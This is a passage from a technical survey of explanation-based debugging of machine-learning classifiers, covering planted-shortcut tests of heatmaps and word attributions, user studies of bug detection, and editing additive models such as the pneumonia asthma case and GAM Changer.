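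One example is a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT. It correctly rated a book review as negative, with high confidence, but the words that contributed most included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Deleting some of them turned the prediction positive, although the review still contained phrases such as "too slow" and "give up". Inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a favourable review turned that prediction negative. A standard robustness test, which replaces words with synonyms, had missed the fault because it did not change the first prediction at all.

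On about 8,000 predictions that people had judged, TOKI's accuracy was 142% higher than that of a baseline that trusted a prediction whenever the classifier was confident. Confidence was a poor guide to which predictions to trust, because some confident predictions relied on irrelevant words and some low-confidence ones relied on sensible words.

Relatedness in meaning is still only a proxy for relevance to the task. Checking for it should flag "Posting" in the newsgroup data. It would presumably not flag "lake" in a classifier of bird descriptions, because lakes and waterbirds are related, even though relying on "lake" is the same shortcut as relying on the background in Waterbirds.

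## How reliably explanations reveal a bug

Explanations revealed that classifiers were relying on the copyright tag in the horse photographs and the word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages. These successes don't show how often people study a faulty classifier's explanations and miss the bug. To measure this, researchers plant a known bug and check whether the explanations reveal it.

Explanation-based debugging can go wrong in three ways. The explanation may omit a bug, or point to one that the classifier doesn't have. It may also show a bug correctly to a person who then approves the classifier anyway. A more accurate explanation will not necessarily help with the last problem.

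### Planting a bug and checking that it took hold

A planted shortcut is useful for testing explanations only if the classifier has learned it. In their 2020 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. When they gave it skies and bamboo forests without any animals, it chose the label associated with the background 97% of the time.

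Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this kind of check into a number, the spurious score. Take images that don't contain the shortcut and that the network doesn't assign to the shortcut's class $c$, and add the shortcut to each of them. The score is the share that the network now assigns to $c$:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x_{+s}) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\big),$$

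where $x_{+s}$ is the image $x$ with the shortcut $s$ added. The pure watermark rule from the earlier example would score 1, and a classifier that uses only the mouth would score 0. Adebayo and colleagues treated a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut they tested.

Planting a bug in text takes more care, because readers may notice a clumsy one without any explanation. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) criticise an earlier experiment for making sentences ungrammatical by inserting the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones. They instead removed every negative sentence containing "movie" and left the rest unchanged. A language model trained on this data classified 47.5% of the test sentences containing "movie" correctly,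 about the same as random guessing.

### Heatmaps showed the background but not the wrong labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran 15 attribution methods on the bird-and-dog network and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that puts all the relevance on the background. They used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of the gradient scored below 0.08. Against a more lenient template, which weights the background by the relevance it receives in a picture without an animal, all 15 scored at least 0.78, so the heatmaps did reflect the bug.

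Heatmaps were less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, which lowered the network's test accuracy from 94% to 88%. For each mislabelled image, they compared the heatmap from this network with one from a network that had learned the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, too high for the heatmap to reveal the error. This may be because a dog occupies the same pixels whatever its label.

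The test for model contamination reset the weights of an ImageNet network one layer at a time, starting at the output. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change as soon as the top layers are random. The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back to the input, hardly changed. The same was true of several related methods, including one version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

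Inputs from the wrong domain were hard to recognise by eye. A gradient heatmap for a picture of clothing looked much the same whether the network was trained on clothing or on handwritten digits (similarity 0.70), although the two pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

### Word scores depend on details of the method

In text, the same method can find a shortcut in one network and miss it in another. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added examples with special words to three collections of reviews and comments. In the simplest version of the shortcut, one word indicates the label; in another, that word does so only if a second special word is present; in the last, the order of two words indicates the label. Networks trained with these examples learned the rules, reaching at least 99.7% accuracy on texts where only the rule helps, compared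 with 50% for networks trained without them.

The table gives precision for short film-review sentences. Precision is the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, counting only the top word for the simplest version and the top two for the others. BERT is a transformer, and an LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time.

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
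|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

A word enters the network as a vector, so its gradient is also a vector, which the method has to reduce to one number. In BERT, taking the vector's length finds the planted words almost every time, while taking the mean of its components, in which positive and negative values can cancel, misses more than half of them. Both results are called "the gradient", so a developer may not know which one a software package computes.

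LIME is the most consistent of the four methods, though its precision for two-word shortcuts falls to between 0.66 and 0.80 on reviews about ten times as long. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between 1.00 and 0.29 for gradient times input is too large to attribute to variation between runs. A developer who tests a method on one network with a one-word shortcut can't assume that it will work on another network.

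### A hospital tag that nobody expects

In all these tests, the researchers knew which pixels or words to check. The 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues covered the harder case of a practitioner who doesn't know there is a shortcut. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age in five categories), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs (to name the breed). The shortcut was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class. For example, the tag marked the hands of children before puberty.

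For heatmaps, they defined three measures, each a structural similarity:

- *Known signal* compares the faulty network's heatmap for an image with the tag to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. It should be high.
- *Cause for concern* compares the heatmaps of a faulty and a sound network for the same image without the tag. If it is high, a practitioner who has only such images will see nothing unusual.
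- *False alarm* compares the heatmaps of a sound and a faulty network for an image with the tag. If it is high, the sound network will look faulty too. A variant compares the sound network's heatmap with the ideal one.

The table gives the values for the tag. The two other methods in the experiment mostly scored close to the plain gradient.

| Measure | Hands, gradient | Hands, Guided Backprop. | Knees, gradient | Knees, Guided Backprop. | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, Guided Backprop. |
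|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The false alarms are the most worrying result. On the dog photographs, the gradient heatmap of a sound network matched the tag-only ideal slightly better (0.76) than that of the faulty network (0.71), so someone who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which network relied on it. Guided Backpropagation has the best known-signal scores and the worst false-alarm scores. Its insensitivity to the top layers in the 2020 experiment would explain both, because it marks a conspicuous tag whether or not the network uses it. The false alarms are a good reason to check a heatmap by editing the image, as Lapuschkin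 and colleagues did with the copyright tag.

All the heatmap methods did poorly at revealing the blur, even to someone who knew about it. Concept vectors did better on visible shortcuts. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores distinguished faulty networks from sound ones, with no false alarms for sound networks. Concept vectors also failed to reveal the blur. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of faulty and sound networks did not differ detectably.

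With influence functions, more of the most influential training images for a tagged hand carried the tag when the network was faulty than when it was healthy. But those images all come from the pre-puberty class, so a practitioner who checks only whether the influential examples have the right class will conclude that the faulty network is healthy.

### Why it matters to know what to look for

All three kinds of explanation depend on a choice the user makes first. For a heatmap, the user chooses an image and a class, and the heatmap can highlight the tag only if the image contains it and the class is the one associated with it. For a concept vector, the user chooses the concept. For an influence function, the user chooses the test image and must also notice that the influential training images share a tag. Users who already know about the tag can make the right choice immediately, but others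 can make it only by luck.

The rarer the shortcut, the more luck a person needs to find it. In the film-review data of Idahl and colleagues, fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contain "movie". A person who reads the explanations of 20 random sentences therefore has less than a 49% chance of meeting the bug, and a single highlighted word is weak evidence of a pattern. The copyright tag was on about a fifth of the horse photographs, so ten random horse photographs would have an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. Many user studies show participants only examples that contain the bug, which, as Idahl and colleagues point out, leaves out the work of finding those examples. They suggest clustering the explanations, as SpRAy does, to make the search faster.

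The calculation also shows where the cause-for-concern measure is too strict. It treats a shortcut as unknown only if the practitioner sees no image containing it, but an ordinary validation set usually contains many such images, as with the watermarked faces. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not know about the copyright tag until they found it using heatmaps. It seems more accurate to say that the user must come across the shortcut and recognise it as one, which is likely for a common, visible tag and unlikely for a rare word or a blur.

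### Can a machine read what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the measures themselves. They constructed perfect heatmaps and heatmaps of pure noise for a toy task with simple shapes. The perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and the noise scored 0.965. On cause for concern, they scored 0.991 and 0.996 respectively. Such small differences make the scores hard to interpret. The values around 0.35 for the X-rays are also hard to interpret. They indicate weak similarity on the scale that Adebayo and colleagues use, so the heatmaps of faulty and sound networks did differ, but the heatmaps of two sound networks with different starting weights might differ as much.

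Cardozo and colleagues therefore replaced the human user with a second classifier. For each shortcut (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks from different starting weights. The second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict which kind each explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. In theory, a perfect classifier's loss, in bits, is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions differ. Real classifiers were not perfect, so the researchers report accuracy, where 50% means that the explanations carry no usable information.

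Every method scored above 50%. On one set of synthetic images, influential training examples scored 80–89%, heatmaps 72–83% and extracted concepts 71–74%. On a more colourful set, heatmaps scored 99–100%, while the others ranged from 57% to 87%. Heatmaps on that second set revealed the faulty networks in at least 98% of cases, even when the images lacked the shortcut and came from classes unrelated to it. People saw no obvious sign of a fault in those heatmaps.

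This refutes the idea that an explanation contains traces of a shortcut only when the shortcut is in the image. It doesn't refute the finding, which Cardozo and colleagues accept, that people fail to detect unknown shortcuts. Their detector isn't detecting an unknown shortcut either, because it was trained on 70 networks with the same one. A developer able to train those networks already knows about the square or the stripe, and could add it to some images and compute the spurious score. The result would matter more in practice if a detector trained on some shortcuts could recognise a different one.

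### People who see the evidence and approve the model

For the 2020 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With heatmaps from the plain gradient, the median rating was 4 for a sound model, 2 for one with a background shortcut and 1 for one with wrong training labels. But most of those who rejected the mislabelled model cited its wrong predictions, and participants rejected the models with reset weights and unfamiliar breeds for the same reason. Measuring accuracy would have revealed these three bugs without heatmaps.

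The background shortcut was the only bug that left the predictions looking right. With this bug, most participants said that the heatmap failed to highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. They could also judge the predictions unusually well because many people recognise dog breeds, so it is unclear what they would have done with X-rays.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals, but did not tell the other, "blinded" group. The table gives the median ratings on the same kind of scale.

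| What participants saw | Sound model, blinded | Sound model, told | Faulty model, blinded | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Explanations helped the blinded group somewhat, lowering its median rating of the faulty model from 4 with predictions only to 3 with any explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and with influential images the sound model also got a 3. The warning didn't help people who saw heatmaps, even though heatmaps clearly marked the tag in the measurements on dogs. Concept scores may have worked better because each one is named, for example "tag", which leaves less for the reader to interpret.

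Professionals working with tables do not do much better. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. They had prepared six issues of the kind practitioners meet at work. For example, they had replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values badly. Each data scientist used either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which sums one curve per column and needs no separate explanation. The data scientists found 2.5 of the six issues on average, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as a find.

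Four of the 11 data scientists noticed the age problem, which showed up in the plots as a spike at 38. One who didn't said that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Here the explanation had omitted nothing, but the data scientists who missed the age problem took the spike as a fact about income rather than a sign of damaged data.

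Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 practitioners and gave about half of them nonsensical charts, in which the least important columns appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others but rated it about as ready for deployment. Only 18.3% of all participants rated its readiness for deployment as low. Participants with more machine learning experience gave lower ratings.

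Planted-bug studies with images have had similar results. In *Two4Two* (2021), 30 people used sorted example images to study a classifier of computer-generated animals. 43% found the shortcut based on the animals' colour, and 47% found the one based on their rotation. Most participants (83–90%) correctly dismissed features that the classifier did not use. A follow-up, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), compared this simple display with automatically discovered concepts and with counterfactuals. Neither did significantly better, though counterfactuals helped people find the strongest bias.

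A bad explanation can also mislead people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,150 online participants learned from five examples to predict a classifier's output. Those who received heatmaps unrelated to the classifier predicted worse than those who received none.

### Do newer methods do better?

Several recent methods depend less on the user already suspecting a particular bug. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) start from a public dictionary of 6,144 visual features. They generate counterfactuals along these features and rank the features by how often the edit changes the classifier's decision. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, rail tracks and graffiti ranked just behind features of the car body. Earlier work had reported the graffiti, but not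 the tracks. A person still decides from before-and-after pictures whether a feature is legitimate, but doesn't have to think of it first. The ranking also guards against false alarms, because editing a feature that the classifier doesn't use will not change its decisions. However, the freight cars are only one demonstration, and they don't show how often the method finds or misses bugs.

For text, *UNMASK* (2026) screens candidate cues before it generates any counterfactuals. Suppose "never" correlates with contradictions. The method takes the sentence pairs that contain "never" but aren't contradictions and checks whether the classifier labels them contradictions more often than it does without the word. It then uses a statistical test to discard cues for which the difference could be due to chance. The screening requires training examples that break the pattern, so it can't test a cue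 that appears in only one class, as the hospital tag did.

Concept methods have had mixed results. *Hide and Seek* (2026) raised the share of images with a planted shortcut from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. As the networks came to prefer the shortcut, the method's scores for real concepts fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections. Low scores for legitimate concepts might therefore reveal a shortcut that nobody has named, although the anatomical concepts in the X-ray experiment failed to do so. But a developer with a single network has no series to compare it with and would need to know what score is normal. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also reports that a concept vector can accurately separate images with and without a concept while relying on something that merely accompanies it, so its score may misidentify what the classifier uses.

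Tests with planted shortcuts have become common, even for sound recordings. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) looks for recurring concepts in the segments that explain a decision. But many of these tests still check only the easier case. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) plants a patch on dog images and looks for it in the explanations of ship images with the same patch.

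Most recent user studies don't measure whether explanations help people find bugs. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched highlighted parts of images to concept explanations, which tests whether the concepts are understandable. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. Neither group had to find a bug, so these studies can't show whether people now miss fewer of them. A high trust rating may even be a bad sign in debugging, since a good explanation of a faulty classifier should lower people's trust in its classifications.

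## Editing models whose parameters can be read

The most direct way to fix a bug is to change the parameter that causes it. Most explanations don't allow this. Changing a SHAP value, for example, doesn't change the model, because the value only summarises what the model does. But in some simple models the explanation shows the parameters themselves, so a person can correct a number or redraw a curve, and the next prediction uses the change without retraining.

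### One curve per column

For tables, the usual model of this kind is the generalised additive model. With two classes, it computes the log-odds as a sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the positive class, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_j$ is a curve that turns the value in column $j$ into a positive or negative score. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. Because the scores add up, plots of the $k$ curves show the whole model. Some versions add terms for pairs of columns, and a person can read these terms as heatmaps. One such version, the explainable boosting machine, builds each curve from thousands of small decision trees that use only that column.

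A model with readable parameters can be as accurate as an unreadable one. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They compared the models by area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. The additive model with pairwise interactions reached 0.858, a random forest 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843.

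### The asthma case

The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. The predictions were meant to help doctors admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In the additive model, the term for asthma was negative, so a history of asthma appeared to lower the risk of dying. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective. A hospital that relied on the model might therefore send asthmatic patients home, even though their lower death rate depended on being admitted.

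Test accuracy can't expose this bug, because the patients in the test set had received the same care. Unlike the copyright tag on the horse photographs, asthma is relevant to the prediction, but the model uses it in the wrong direction for this decision. But in the lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the care that patients actually get.

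Researchers first met the problem in the mid-1990s, when a set of readable rules learned from pneumonia data included the rule that asthma lowers risk. Their neural networks were more accurate and had presumably learned the same thing. They could have dealt with asthma in a network, for instance by deleting the column and retraining, but they chose logistic regression because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The additive model later gave this worry some support, because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that aggressive treatment explains these effects too.

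To see what an edit does, take a patient whose other scores and baseline add up to log-odds of −2.0, and suppose the asthma term is −0.6. The total is −2.6, which corresponds to a risk of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.6}} = 6.9\%.$$

Setting the asthma term to zero gives log-odds of −2.0 and a risk of 11.9%. A doctor who believes that asthma raises the risk could change the term to +0.6 instead, which gives 19.8%. The data can't show which edit is right, because it contains few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment. The effect on the probability also depends on the patient's other scores. If they add up to 0, removing the −0.6 raises the risk from 35.4% to 50%.

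Training normally centres each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. If a tenth of the patients have asthma and score −0.6, the others score about +0.07. Deleting the whole term sets both scores to zero without changing the average log-odds, so the editor doesn't have to adjust the baseline.

### What doctors and data scientists edited

Caruana and colleagues described the repair, but only someone who could write code could make it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program in which the user selects part of a curve with the mouse and changes it. The user can drag the selected scores up or down, set them to zero, match them to a neighbouring value or replace them with a straight line. Another tool makes the selected part rise or fall steadily while changing the scores as little as possible. The program recomputes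 accuracy after each edit and keeps a history, so the user can return to any earlier version.

A physician on the team used it to edit a model trained on 26,564 patients to predict whether a child in hospital should be treated for sepsis. The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F, although there's no physiological reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F. The physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The physician also levelled a dip between 103 and 104°F, which may have appeared because doctors had delayed treatment to see whether the fever would respond to medicine. For very low blood pressure, the physician raised the risk even though many of these readings were probably measurement errors, because false alarms seemed preferable to missed cases. Wang and colleagues note that they might edit in the opposite direction for prostate cancer screening, where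 false alarms do more harm.

They also set the asthma term in the pneumonia model to zero and corrected the curve for age, which dropped sharply after 100. Levelling that drop affected only 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, produced two false alarms and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Any edit affecting so few patients, good or bad, would barely change overall accuracy, so GAM Changer also reports accuracy for the selected patients alone. It also showed that a disproportionate number of these patients were women, who on average live longer. The argument for these edits rests on medical judgement. To test it, Wang and colleagues planned to monitor the sepsis model in a large hospital.

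Seven data scientists then tried the program on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. They disagreed about one of its curves, in which the score for repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, levelled off and then fell. Five of them thought the initial rise made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of these five removed it anyway, one explaining, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another left it alone, and another wanted to ask a finance expert first. So two people can both understand a curve and still disagree about whether it shows a bug or a legitimate pattern.

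This kind of editing can also work for images if a few named features describe each one. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) uses an explainable boosting machine to find overshooting tops, the domes that strong thunderstorms push up through their own cloud layer, in satellite images. Editing the model changes which combinations of feature values count as a detection. Linear regression doesn't allow changes to only part of a feature's range, because each weight applies to the whole range.

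### Why an edit can fail when columns are correlated

The asthma calculation assumed that only one column carried the effect. Suppose the table also records inhaler use, and that all the asthmatic patients and no others use inhalers. The data then determines only the sum of the two terms. Training could split the −0.6 between them in any way, and every split would give the same predictions until somebody edits the model.

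| Asthma term | Inhaler term | Risk before the edit | Risk after setting the asthma term to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 6.9% | 9.1% |
| +0.2 | −0.8 | 6.9% | 5.7% |

The edit removes only half of the bug in the second row and makes the prediction worse in the third, though an editor would have little reason to change the third row's asthma term, which already looks right. Setting both terms to zero gives 11.9% in every row, but the editor has to know that the columns belong together. Deleting the asthma column and retraining wouldn't help, because the inhaler column would take on the full −0.6.

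*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) discusses the general problem, called concurvity, in which other columns' curves can together approximate the curve of one column. It can occur without two nearly identical columns, so a table of pairwise correlations may miss it. When a user selects part of a curve, GAM Changer gives a partial warning by listing the other columns on which the selected patients differ most from all patients, but the user still has to decide what to do about those columns.

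Another approach is to train the model so that its curves overlap less, which *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) does by penalising correlation between their outputs. In a test with seven input features, some of them strongly related, this method identified the three that the outcome directly depended on. An ordinary penalty on the size of the curves found the same three but did not reduce the overlap. If two columns are interchangeable, though, no penalty can determine which one should carry the effect. If the whole effect ends up in the inhaler column, the editor must recognise the bug there.

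#### Missing columns

A column missing from the table can cause similar trouble. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes a model that predicted whether the ground had spread sideways, using data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch after the 2011 earthquake. Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, yet the model's score for groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep was negative. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and only two of those had spread. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that the others were stable because of something the table doesn't record, such as soil type.

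They replaced the groundwater and shaking curves with smooth, steadily rising or falling curves fitted to the believable parts of the originals, and replaced the curve for distance to the river with a step. They also replaced the parts of three pairwise terms that departed furthest from the new curves. Test accuracy fell from 80% to 75% and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edited model corrected 56 of the original's errors but made 109 new ones, 78 of them false alarms. One site close to the river had been shaken hard but hadn't spread. The original model classified it correctly, mainly because it gave a score of −3.7 for being near the river in strong shaking. The edit changed this score to +3.2, which agrees with physics, and the edited model misclassified the site.

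Hsiao and colleagues consider the loss acceptable for a model whose reasoning is sound. Their case would be stronger if the edited model did better somewhere else. All the test sites come from the same earthquake as the training data, so the results don't show whether the original model was exploiting local soil conditions that wouldn't recur in another city or the edit removed useful information. If soil measurements exist, adding a column for soil type would be a better repair than redrawing the curves.

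In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) could compare both situations because they created the mismatch themselves. They split each of three tabular datasets (on income, house prices and heart disease) into two parts with different patterns. They trained a neural network on one part and gave 43 participants a rule derived from the other as background knowledge. One group could only read a decision tree that approximated the network. A second group could rewrite the tree, which the program then turned back into a network. A third group could also have the program improve their rules. The table gives the average accuracy of the resulting models.

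| What participants could do | Data the network was trained on | Data behind the participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edit by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edit with automatic suggestions | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Editing by hand lowered the model's score by 19 points on the first kind of data and raised it by 22 on the second, so whether it repaired the model depends on which kind of data the model will be used on. The automatic suggestions recovered part of the loss and cut the average editing time from about seven minutes to just over three. Both groups of editors also predicted their model's output better than the readers did, even when the editors could not see the rules.

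### EluciDebug and the weights of words

Text classifiers can be just as easy to edit. Naive Bayes, an old and simple method, also adds up scores. For two folders $a$ and $b$ and an e-mail in which word $w$ occurs $n_w$ times, the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} + \sum_w n_w \log\frac{P(w \mid a)}{P(w \mid b)}.$$

The first term depends on how many messages each folder contains. The others depend on how common each word is in the two folders, which the classifier estimates as

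$$P(w \mid a) = \frac{F_{wa} + s_{wa}}{\sum_v (F_{va} + s_{va})}.$$

$F_{wa}$ is the number of times the word occurs in folder $a$, and $s_{wa}$ is a small extra count, normally 1, which prevents a probability of zero.

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) let users adjust the extra count. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an e-mail program and has a bar for each word and folder, which the user drags to change $s_{wa}$. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 90 times in each of two folders, hockey and baseball. "Canadian" occurs three times in hockey and once in baseball, so its probabilities are 4/100 and 2/100, and each occurrence in a new message doubles the odds of hockey. If a user drags the hockey bar until the extra count is 9, the word's hockey probability becomes 12/108, and each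 occurrence multiplies the odds by 5.6. When the user later labels more messages, EluciDebug increases the extra count in proportion, so that the new data doesn't outweigh the correction.

Kulesza and colleagues designed EluciDebug on the principle that an explanation should be true to the model and include everything the model uses, without overwhelming the reader. These aims conflict when a classifier uses thousands of words, so they simplified the classifier instead of the explanation. The classifier started with the ten most informative words, and their tests had shown no gain from using up to 50. They also held that users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself and undo them, and that the program should never ignore a correction and should show even small effects. EluciDebug therefore marks every prediction that has just changed and uses arrows to show whether its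 confidence rose or fell.

In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. The classifier started with ten labelled messages, and participants could label any of 1,185 more. One group could only label messages, while the other had the full program. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a folder's messages that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that folder that are right.

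| | Labels only | Full EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, average | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed and adjusted, average | not possible | 34.5, 8.2 and 18.3 |
| F1 with the selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

When the classifier used only the selected words, each action by people who could edit it improved it about twice as much as each action by people who could only label. But when Kulesza and colleagues let the classifier use every word, the labels from the second group produced the best classifiers. Editing is therefore most useful when labels are scarce, as when someone sets up a new folder. The experiment measured how well people could teach the classifier a topic. It had no planted shortcut, so it doesn't show how well they would remove one.

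### People as correctors

People correct the parts of a model that they notice. EluciDebug's users scored 14.1 out of 16 on questions about the role of words but only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about folder size, although the same explanation showed both. The word controls also seem to have drawn users away from labelling, and three of the 40 didn't label any messages.

Their corrections can be imprecise too. In a preliminary study by Chen and colleagues, 14 students often knew which columns should matter but not where to put the thresholds, such as the resting blood pressure at which the risk of heart disease rises. A feature that looks wrong may be useful. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of product reviews in which the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. Someone reading a list of word weights could easily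 mistake this one for an error and change it. People who see the model's weights before giving their opinion may also repeat a chance pattern back to the model as if it were their own knowledge, so that the same evidence counts twice.

#### Does giving feedback make people trust a model more?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on this. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) had 180 people review a hockey-and-baseball classifier that was right about 75% of the time. Another 180 reviewed one that was right about 95% of the time. Some participants saw the three most influential words in each message as an explanation. Some could correct the predicted topic or suggest better words, while others could give no feedback. With the weaker classifier, being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust, while seeing explanations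 increased frustration and reduced trust. Participants had an especially bad experience when they saw explanations but could not give feedback. With the better classifier, asking people to suggest words without showing them an explanation reduced trust.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found the reverse with a simulated system that detects objects in images. People who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate than people who didn't, even when it improved in response.

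In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, the same researchers (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) looked for the reason in three further experiments. In the first, participants who adjusted the boxes around detected objects again trusted the system less than those who only marked detections as right or wrong. Telling them that the system was learning from their feedback made no difference. In the other two, participants chose the words that best indicated a text's topic, and the negative effect disappeared. The systems' accuracy stayed constant in all three experiments, but participants thought the image system was getting worse and the text system better.

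Honeycutt and colleagues' explanation is that correcting a misplaced box draws attention to failure because the box is plainly wrong, while choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion and feels like adapting the system to oneself. This fits the results for participants who suggested words in Smith-Renner and colleagues' study, but it fits less well for those who corrected topics, since labelling a hockey message as baseball is also plainly an error. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as using images or text, so subjectivity may be only part of the answer. For debugging, the mistaken impressions of progress matter more than trust itself, because someone who thinks a text classifier is improving when it isn't may stop correcting too early or keep a harmful edit.

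#### Local fixes and overall accuracy

Correcting one wrong prediction usually affects many others. Removing "problems" from the review classifier might fix a complaint it had rated as positive, but would also change the score of every satisfied review containing the word. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied this in sentiment classification, using human participants and simulations. On average, letting people choose features interactively did not improve the classifier, and could make it generalise worse. They warn against tools that encourage quick local changes without showing how those changes affect the whole model.

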